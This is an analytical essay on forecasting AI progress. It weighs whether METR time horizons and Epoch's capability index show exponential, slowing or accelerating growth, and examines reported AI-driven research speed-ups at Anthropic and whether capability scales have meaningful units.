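First, the supply of human-written text is limited, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the high-quality text later this decade. Models can produce more text themselves, but naive training on a model's own output makes later models level off or even get worse. Developers get better results when they spend extra compute on improving or checking the output before training on it, or let models practise in simulations and on tasks with checkable answers. These methods work best in mathematics and software, so a shortage of human data would probably slow progress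 more in other fields.

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, makes the second argument. He says models absorb and recombine concepts that people have already formed, such as force or causality, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. If so, the rapid rise in benchmark scores reflects models mastering what people already know and doesn't indicate how fast they will move beyond it. New concepts would also need testing against the physical world, and faster computers don't speed up a chemical reaction, so progress past human knowledge would be limited by the speed of experiments.

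AI's proofs of famous open problems show that models can go well beyond what people have worked out. These proofs are weaker evidence against Lerchner's claim about concepts, because mathematicians had already stated the problems and a proof needs no experiment. Even if the claim is right, AI could still outdo people at most existing jobs, because few of them require inventing a concept as significant as force in physics.

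### When AI does the research

Sceptics also point out that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Moore's law held only because research effort kept growing. AI companies can't increase their number of human experts 18-fold in a year or two, because training an expert takes many years.

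But this limit mostly disappears if AI systems can do the work of researchers. A company could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking compute from other uses, or within weeks by installing new hardware. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many at the same cost after about 15 months.

In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, 32 times the computing power only doubles output if the number of human researchers is fixed. If the researchers are programs, their number grows with the computing power, so the exponents 0.2 and 0.8 apply to the same quantity and add up to 1. Then 32 times the computing power gives 32 times the output, and diminishing returns to computing vanish, at least in the formula. But the formula assumes that all the researchers can work equally well at once, and even very fast researchers have to wait for their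 experiments. If the experiments need most of the computing power, adding researchers leaves less for each of them to use.

Genewein and colleagues take no position on whether the trend will bend or accelerate. They think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, in which case effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold, but that the present approach might equally reach its natural limits by then. It is also uncertain how fast ability grows with effective compute. If ability rises in proportion, it also grows 1,000-fold, but if every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount of ability, 1,000-fold growth adds only three times that amount, and progress is linear. They regard both outcomes, and anything in between, as possible.

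Growth could be faster than exponential if AI speeds up AI research, though obstacles are expected to bend that growth into an S-shaped curve eventually. Nobody knows how far growth would get before obstacles slowed it, because AI has only just begun to automate AI research and there is no earlier case to estimate from.

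## Is progress steady, slowing or speeding up?

A trend that is about to level off looks almost the same as one that isn't. A logistic curve starts out as an exponential, and the two separate so slowly that most of the growth is over by the time the difference is obvious.

Let L be the ceiling, k the growth rate and t the time measured from the moment when the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling. The two curves are

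**exponential = L × e^(kt)**

**logistic = L × e^(kt) / (1 + e^(kt))**

Dividing the second formula by the first gives 1 − p, where p is the fraction of its ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. So a logistic curve at 10 percent of its ceiling is only 10 percent below the exponential it initially followed. Its growth rate has also fallen by 10 percent, which makes the doubling time slightly longer. The table starts from METR's doubling time of 131 days.

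| Fraction of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at that moment | Largest rise still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 132 days | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 146 days | 10-fold |
| 25% | 25% | 175 days | 4-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 262 days | 2-fold |
| 75% | 75% | 524 days | 1.3-fold |

A 10 percent shortfall in time horizons would be too small to detect. Even a 50 percent shortfall would be well within the error for a single model if its confidence interval were as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's. Yet at 10 percent of the ceiling, time horizons can grow at most tenfold more. If AI were at 10 percent of the ceiling when it could do a 40-hour task, it would never reach a 2,000-hour one, which needs a 50-fold rise.

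Early data can't give a reliable estimate of the ceiling, for the same reason. Suppose a horizon measures one hour, then two hours, and then y hours after another equal interval. The logistic curve through those three points has a ceiling of 1/(1 − y/4) hours. If y is 3.6, the ceiling is 10 hours. If y is 3.8, it is 20 hours, and if y is 4, there is no ceiling. A difference of about 5 percent in one reading doubles the estimated ceiling, and METR's readings are much less precise than that. This is why METR does not rely on a logistic fit while it sees no slowdown.

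"All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-shaped curves) is a common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* finds this annoying but grants that it is technically true, giving the example of an epidemic. The size of the population limits the number of cases in an epidemic, but nobody knows the limit for AI. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help predict whether AI will reach human level unless there is some reason to think the limit is below that level.

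### A curve that had already bent

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models in METR's original measurements, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had considered the same kind of curve and put the inflection point far in the future.

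The disagreement probably comes partly from how the two groups measure errors. METR fits its trend line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimise errors in the horizon itself, so their fit depends almost entirely on the last few models, and GPT-2's two-second horizon hardly affects it.

They also propose a reason for a plateau. OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview in September 2024, began a period in which companies trained models to reason at length before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a second technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying "base" model:

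**horizon = a × base × (1 + b × reasoning)**

Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, and reasoning counts as zero for models without reasoning training. The reasoning curve is still rising when the base curve flattens, so their product can keep looking exponential for a while. Ge and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of such curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, slows as each component levels off, and hardly grows after the last inflection point. On this view, METR's trend continues only if researchers keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

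In their fit, the base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning component would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The table gives the average squared difference between each fitted curve and METR's horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
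| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

This ranking is weak evidence, as Ge and colleagues largely acknowledge. They measured the errors on the same 15 models they had used for fitting. The single logistic has the smallest error mainly because they fitted it to minimise that error, whereas METR's line minimises a different one. The two-part logistic model has six adjustable numbers for its trend, while METR's exponential has two. Only about seven of the 15 models were trained to reason, and the last of them came out almost seven months before the predicted inflection point for reasoning, so that date is also an extrapolation.

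Ge and colleagues say they want to show that the exponential forecast is fragile, but they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version of their paper at the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### How the forecast has done

The single logistic failed almost at once. METR's horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 137 minutes, so the curve was probably at two hours or less at its inflection point in June, and its ceiling, which is twice that, was about four hours at most. But Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, as discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September 2026. METR has changed its tasks since Ge and colleagues took their data, and the first change raised GPT-5's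 horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about six hours, still less than a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's horizon.

The two-part model took longer to fail. Ge and colleagues report that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens while METR's line keeps climbing. The two are far apart by January 2029, when the forecast ends. A line that starts at GPT-5's horizon and doubles about every seven months reaches about seven hours in July 2026. If reasoning was halfway to its ceiling then, the horizon could at most roughly double again, to 14 hours, or about 22 hours after the same correction for the new tasks. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is almost twice that 22-hour limit.

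Growth had sped up by the time it was predicted to plateau, so even METR's forecast, which assumed a seven-month doubling time, was much too low.

A supporter of the two-part model could say that there has been another breakthrough since, and add a third component. That might be right, but if any continued growth can count as a new breakthrough, no data can refute the model. Testing it would require saying in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how often to expect one, which Ge and colleagues leave to others.

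A plateau at some higher level is still compatible with the data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's version 1.1 results by estimating task difficulty and model ability together. Four curves, including one that levels off, fit the results about equally well and give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. The exponential curve doubles every 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1). If GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon is roughly right, any ceiling must be above 40 hours, but these data don't show whether it would be closer to 100 hours or 100,000.

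### Eight curves and a test on unseen data

Epoch AI compared steady growth with faster growth in April 2026, using a better test than the fit to past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. On the first two, a straight line corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, at least roughly. (What a point on such an index means is a separate problem.)

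The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a single straight line, and the second used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. The third could bend once, at whichever date best fit the data. The other five got steeper over time, ranging from a barely accelerating curve to a hyperbola.

Epoch AI tested the curves by fitting each one to the early models only and predicting the scores of later ones. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the data. It compared the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. A curve that fits the past by luck tends to do badly on this test, because it has to predict scores it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping single observations changed which curve did best, and repeated everything with the data prepared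 in four different ways.

The pair of lines did best overall on the ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. The pair of lines predicts steady growth after this one change of pace, whereas a smooth curve has to spread the change over several years and predicts that growth will keep getting steeper. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

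Two problems limit what this shows about whether progress is steady, slowing or speeding up. First, none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so Epoch AI mostly tested steady growth against acceleration, while Ge and colleagues mostly tested steady growth against a plateau. Second, Epoch AI already knew when it chose the curves that progress had sped up around the time of the first reasoning models. Testing the curves on unseen scores helps avoid choosing the wrong slope, but it doesn't correct for choosing the break with hindsight.

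Only WeirdML showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on work under such conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models heavily. If that explains the difference, the speed-up may be much smaller on work that is hard to check. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real speed-up.

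### Steady since the jump

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this work and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models before them had gained 6 points a year.

The data show no further change of pace within the reasoning period. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Scores rose by 14.8 points a year between the first two models and by 14.9 between the last two. Most of these scores could be off by about three points, so they could mask a moderate speed-up or slowdown. But if the gains from reasoning had been running out by mid-2026, as Ge and colleagues' fit implies, growth should have been clearly slower between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

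Their claim that base models had already begun to level off in 2024 also looks doubtful. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year apart, had nearly the same score. Over the next year, up to the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. So these models were improving faster around the supposed inflection point than before it. This is also a problem for Epoch AI's account, because 11 points a year is not far below the rate for reasoning models. The speed-up may have begun before o1, or companies may have trained the last non-reasoning models with some of the methods used for reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that its dividing line isn't clean, since reinforcement learning, longer "thinking" and the use of more compute per answer arrived within a few months of each other.

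Progress paused in the summer of 2026. By mid-August, no model released after Claude Fable 5 had beaten its score, which left the record two points below the trend, or about seven weeks behind. Pauses of that length are common when a handful of companies release a few big models a year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that growth is speeding up again comes from models that the public can't use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

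The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The commentator thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with progress having jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published, to 1.9.

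METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, which implies that Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. But the estimate is subjective, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain may not carry over to the whole company.

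Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists what Anthropic cut from METR's report, including estimates of how much training had sped up, how progress divided between compute, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. It tentatively found no major bottleneck within the next 12 months, but readers cannot check that finding without the missing analysis.

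### Better research or simply more of it

The most obvious alternative is that Anthropic's progress sped up because it put in more resources. METR ruled out the simplest version, faster growth in training compute, which is a problem for forecasts that tie progress closely to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model of AI research to derive that time horizons should grow in proportion to the growth of compute. The model assumes that software improvements cannot keep producing further improvements without more hardware. If Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed while compute grew at its usual rate, either something else grew faster or that assumption does not hold.

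Xataka mentions hiring as a rival explanation for the speed-up, and Anthropic probably did add staff, since it had plenty of money to hire with. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, equivalent to 81-fold growth in a year. Extra staff could speed up progress without any change in the growth of training compute. It is hard to say how much of the speed-up they explain without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

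Anthropic was also catching up. The table shows the best public score on Epoch AI's index at three dates. The first two dates roughly mark METR's baseline period, and the third is the date of the last release in the data.

| | March 2024 | October 2025 | August 2026 | Points a year, first period | Points a year, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9 | 18.0 |
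| OpenAI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 161.7 | 15.0 | 13.5 |
| Best of any company | 126.5 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.8 | 14.4 |

Anthropic's public models did improve faster than before, by a factor of 1.4, but OpenAI's improved slightly more slowly and the overall record rose at almost the same rate. Anthropic was three points behind the record in October 2025 and held it by the following summer. A company can improve faster by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, without speeding up the field as a whole. Todd similarly argues that Anthropic's revenue grew partly because it took customers from competitors.

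The table can't rule out a real acceleration, because it stops in August 2026 and leaves out every internal model. But it does mean that anyone who applies the factor of 1.9 to AI in general is relying on one company, one index of easily checked tasks and a few months of mostly secret data. There is also evidence against an acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

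Current evidence best fits one change in the pace of public models' progress, in 2024, followed by steady exponential growth. A second change may have started inside Anthropic.

### What would tell the curves apart

Epoch AI's trend can be tested on 1 January 2027, when it reaches 170 ECI points. The 90 percent interval for a record-setting model released then is 166.2 to 176.4. The table compares this trend with two alternatives. In one, AI was already halfway to its ceiling at the starting point, so the horizon can double only once more, which is equivalent to about five ECI points. In the other, growth has sped up by METR's factor of 1.9. The ECI figures start from the trend's value of 162 in June 2026, and the horizons start from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September.

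| | ECI, January 2027 | ECI, July 2027 | 50 percent horizon, July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | under 167 | under 167 | under 80 hours |
| Steady | 170 | 177 | about 180 hours |
| Sped up 1.9-fold | 177 | 190 | about 730 hours |

The January scores could easily be ambiguous, since both alternatives are near the edges of the interval. By July 2027 the three paths are at least ten points apart on the ECI, and a typical score has an uncertainty range of about six points, so that summer's scores should show whether there is a nearby ceiling or a large speed-up. Time horizons are less useful because steady and faster growth would differ by two doublings in July, while METR's interval for a single model has been as wide as 3.7 doublings. METR also warns that it may measure models well after their release and that it skips some entirely.

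A higher ceiling would take longer to detect. If the ceiling is ten times June's level, the ECI would be only about four points below the steady line in July 2027 and about eight below in January 2028. If it is a hundred times June's level, nobody would see the slowdown before AI can do tasks that take a person a year.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and its budget can no longer grow faster than everything else. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate reported in November 2026, so growth had not slowed by then. The prediction will have failed if the doubling time is still under four months at the end of 2027.

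Results on benchmarks that companies don't train for, such as WeirdML, would help explain a speed-up as well as detect it. If AI is making research better generally, progress on WeirdML should eventually accelerate too. If progress speeds up only in programming and mathematics, targeted training is the more likely cause.

A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because companies might choose it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. If they follow through, the public record of progress will flatten much as it would near a ceiling, but progress could resume as soon as the companies changed their minds.

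## Do the measuring scales have meaningful units?

The same AI models improve in a straight line on one widely used scale and exponentially on another. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models gain a fairly steady number of points a year, while on METR's chart the length of task they can complete doubles every few months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that the two scales are closely related:

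**time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

C is a model's capability score in the paper's original units. Adding 0.19 to C doubles the horizon, so if C rises steadily, the horizon in hours grows exponentially. The table compares the formula's output with METR's measurements.

| Model | Capability score | Horizon by the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
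| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | about an hour |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The formula matches the data partly because Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 60 percent of the models METR had measured. But it also matched the rest, and it explains why the two charts look different. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose by about one unit and the horizon grew 34-fold. Whether AI capability grew exponentially over that period depends on which of these scales, if either, measures capability.

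### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. The runner-up may be a second behind the winner or an hour behind. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, and on it 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 283 and 293 kelvins, so the higher temperature is about 3.5 percent hotter.

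Different claims about AI progress need different kinds of scale. "This model is better than that one" needs only a scale that ranks models. "Progress is speeding up" compares the sizes of steps, so it needs an interval scale. "Capability doubles every seven months" and "the gap is a hundredfold" need a ratio scale.

Lewis (2026), in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI provides even an interval scale of capability. Some are good ratio scales of something else, such as hours or the odds of winning, but nobody knows how to convert those quantities into capability. Equal steps on such a scale could therefore correspond to unequal steps in capability.

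### How the capabilities index gets its units

No single benchmark covers both weak and strong models, so Ho and colleagues joined many together. They assumed that each model has one capability C and each benchmark one difficulty D, related by

**score = σ(α(C − D))**

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models, and a large α means that a small gain in capability produces a big gain in score. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known results. For the original paper, these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible pairings.

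Lewis gives an example in which two models score 88 percent and 27 percent on the same benchmark. If α is 1, the curve reaches 88 percent at two units above the benchmark's difficulty and 27 percent at one unit below it, so the models are three units apart.

The distance between two scores on the capability scale depends on the assumed curve. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose, going from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark takes about one unit of capability, and so does going from 88 to 95 percent. If score rose with capability in a straight line instead, the first step would be more than three times as large as the second. They chose the S-shaped curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in a straight line except where a benchmark is far too easy or too hard. They also tried straight lines cut off at the top and bottom, and Lewis points out that these fitted the data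 equally well.

Changing the curve makes little difference to the index's overall shape, as Lewis concedes. A more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Education researchers face the same problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school, and little in the data shows which is right.

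The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. Epoch AI later rescaled the index, which changed GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 150. That score is 23 percent above o1-mini's in the original units but 10 percent above it in the new ones, so neither percentage is meaningful. The formula for closing a gap, which takes the logarithm of a ratio, therefore doesn't work on the ECI. A forecaster has to divide the difference in points by the points gained per year instead. This requires a score for people, which the original index doesn't have because it included only AI models.

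### Elo ratings and prediction error

Elo ratings, used in chess, come closer to having meaningful units. A simple conversion turns each player's rating into a strength with a true zero, and doubling that strength doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent. This works well for games because being good at a game like chess is nearly the same as winning at it.

Researchers can apply the same method to any test by treating each question as an opponent. If one person gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics test and another gets four, their odds of success are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so by this method the first is 2.25 times as strong. The first person's raw score is 1.5 times as high. Both figures are correct about the test, but neither is a sensible ratio of their mathematical ability. The method also fails at the extremes, even in chess. The best programs would never lose to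 a person, which would make them infinitely stronger by this measure, though much of their advantage comes from avoiding the clear mistakes that people eventually make.

Prediction error also has natural units. Developers measure how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, and the error falls quite regularly as models get more computing power. Lewis compares prediction error to reaction time, which is weakly related to intelligence in people, though someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. Likewise, learning a thousand new words means much more to a person who knows two thousand than to one who knows thirty thousand.

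### Are hours a measure of capability?

Time horizons look like the best candidate for a scale with meaningful units, since hours have a true zero and people care about them. Lewis mainly objects to the consequences of treating capability as proportional to hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later, had one of 719. On a linear scale, the update added 426 minutes, more than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it added 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

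The arithmetic is the same as in the chessboard example, and any quantity that more than doubles gives the same result. A company can reasonably add more revenue in one year than it had ever earned annually before. The result is absurd only as a statement about capability, and few people who use the chart would defend that statement. But they often say that AI capability is growing exponentially, and Lewis is right that this commits them to something very similar.

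The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is harder to judge because its size varies so much between scales. Many people found it less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it was about twice as large on the original index and, by Lewis's calculation, about 30 times as large in hours.

Lewis also suggests that the exponential may come from measuring tasks in human time, which grows exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables takes many times longer than an adult to work them out, and that adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics about an hour. Psychologists who model how long people take on tests usually find that differences in ability multiply the time instead of adding to it. If AI improved by equal steps of difficulty, its horizon in human hours would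 then grow exponentially. METR's data fit this reading, since the share of its tasks that the best models complete has risen in roughly straight lines, and each extra 6 percentage points has corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

Someone could reply that time is what matters and that people do differ a thousandfold in ability. Lewis accepts that the numbers are consistent with either view. If so, an AI system a hundred times as good as the average expert could still be well short of the best expert, and closing a hundredfold gap would mean less than it seems to.

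In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Their estimate was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results more accurately than the METR-style method on tasks left out of the fitting.

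They also estimated each model's ability directly, as the log-odds of success on a task of given difficulty, and plotted that instead of hours. After rescaling, these ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart is a very good record of how likely models are to succeed at METR's tasks, and its straight line doesn't depend on the hours being exactly right. This makes the trend look less like a result of measuring in hours, but it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because ability at METR's tasks is not capability in general.

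Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between ability and task length may change on tasks longer than METR's old ones, which could change forecasts a lot. Getting from 40 hours to a 2,000-hour work year takes 5.6 doublings, or two years at 131 days per doubling. If ability kept rising at the same pace, it would take four years if each of those doublings required twice as much added ability as earlier ones, or one year if each required half as much.

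### When two measures agree for the same bad reason

Part of the evidence for a change of pace in 2024 is that it appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons. Lewis offers another explanation, that the scales themselves both changed at about the level the models had reached that year.

METR's task set combines very short, single-action tasks with longer ones that take many steps. Differences between models are larger on the longer tasks. For example, two models that get a single step right 90 and 95 percent of the time would complete a task of ten independent steps 35 and 60 percent of the time. A model improving at a constant pace would therefore seem to speed up once it had mastered the short tasks. Models' total scores on METR's tasks do start rising faster at about 25 percent, which is where the short tasks run out.

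Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models trained to reason. In Lewis's rough analysis, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or twice as sharply without a statistical adjustment that pulls the benchmarks' slopes closer together. Benchmark designers want tests that distinguish current models, so the tests tend to follow those models' strengths. Two indices built from such tests can therefore agree without providing independent evidence for each other.

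Lewis calls this far from conclusive. The ECI's formula gives each benchmark its own slope, which should keep sharper tests from inflating the scores if the assumed curve is right. The newer benchmarks might also look sharper only because most of the models tested were recent. WeirdML, the machine learning benchmark that showed no speed-up, doesn't establish whether Lewis's explanation is right. It is a single test that separates models less sharply, so we would expect no speed-up there if Lewis is right, but we would also expect none if companies improved their models mainly at other kinds of work.

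The same doubt applies to the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Progress became nearly twice as fast only if a point near the top of the company's index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If it represented about half as much, there would have been no speed-up.

### What survives without equal units

Rescaling a capability measure, for example by taking logarithms or squaring the scores, doesn't change which of two models ranks higher, as long as higher still means better. It also doesn't change when AI passes people, just as a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks still shows correctly when one pan of water becomes hotter than another. Someone who claims only that AI will pass people at a particular kind of work by a particular date therefore doesn't need an interval scale of capability.

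To predict the date, forecasters also need a scale on which past progress has been regular and some reason to expect the regularity to last. They don't need to know whether that scale measures "true" capability. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and 40 hours in September. If it keeps growing by 24 hours every five months, it will reach year-long tasks in 34 years. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold every five months, it will reach them in less than two years. Two readings aren't enough to choose between these forecasts, but the longer record fits the second better.

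The forecast that AI will complete year-long software tasks in 2028 is a sensible extrapolation, because task length is both measured and forecast in hours. The thousandfold gain in capability that O'Neill and colleagues predict is unsupported, because nobody knows how to convert hours into capability. For the same reason, the doubling time for task length can't be used to calculate how quickly AI would close a millionfold gap in "intelligence".

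Human performance is also hard to place on METR's scale. Lewis notes that the people METR hired had a 50 percent horizon of only about 1.5 hours on these tasks, since people often fail or give up on long ones. By that standard AI overtook them in April 2025, when o3 reached 110 minutes, yet o3 was no substitute for a software engineer. Forecasters chose a month or a year of work as a target, but reaching it is different from overtaking people. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a horizon at a fixed success rate is therefore a poor marker of human level, and that a horizon measured relative to people probably grows hyperbolically. The same progress would then be linear, exponential or faster than exponential, depending on the scale.

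METR has since proposed a measure based on the point where AI and human performance cross. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend an estimated $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. Each of six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. This is only one contest, and the human cost is very uncertain, but the result compares AI directly with people in dollars, a unit with a clear meaning.

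Lewis also thinks money is the least bad measure. But a trend won't necessarily continue just because it is measured in a clear unit like dollars. One reader replied to Lewis's essay that Anthropic's revenue, if extrapolated, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years, a forecast hardly anyone would believe.

### Reading the scale near its top

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, which, as Lee explains, left METR with little evidence for an upper limit, so the model's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The shortage of hard enough tasks is also why METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

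Time-horizon measurements had never been very precise. In a January note, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction. It put the error higher for Claude Opus 4.5, whose true horizon it thought could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models' horizons were passing through in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have raised its model's measured horizon by training on similar work, even unintentionally.

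A model's measured horizon also depends on how METR fits a curve to its results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier ones by less. A 20 percent drop is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the recent rate. Lewis describes how doing better on short tasks can also lower a model's horizon. If someone edits Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every short task it failed, its 50 percent horizon falls by about a quarter. This happens because one curve has to fit tasks of all lengths, and failures on short tasks make it flatter. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

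Requiring a higher success rate brings the measured time horizon back into the range that METR's tasks cover. The AI critic Gary Marcus made this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after commentators said that Claude Mythos Preview had broken the chart. The model's 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, and METR's set had plenty of longer tasks. Marcus added that Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI, so the apparent leap depended largely on which chart people used.

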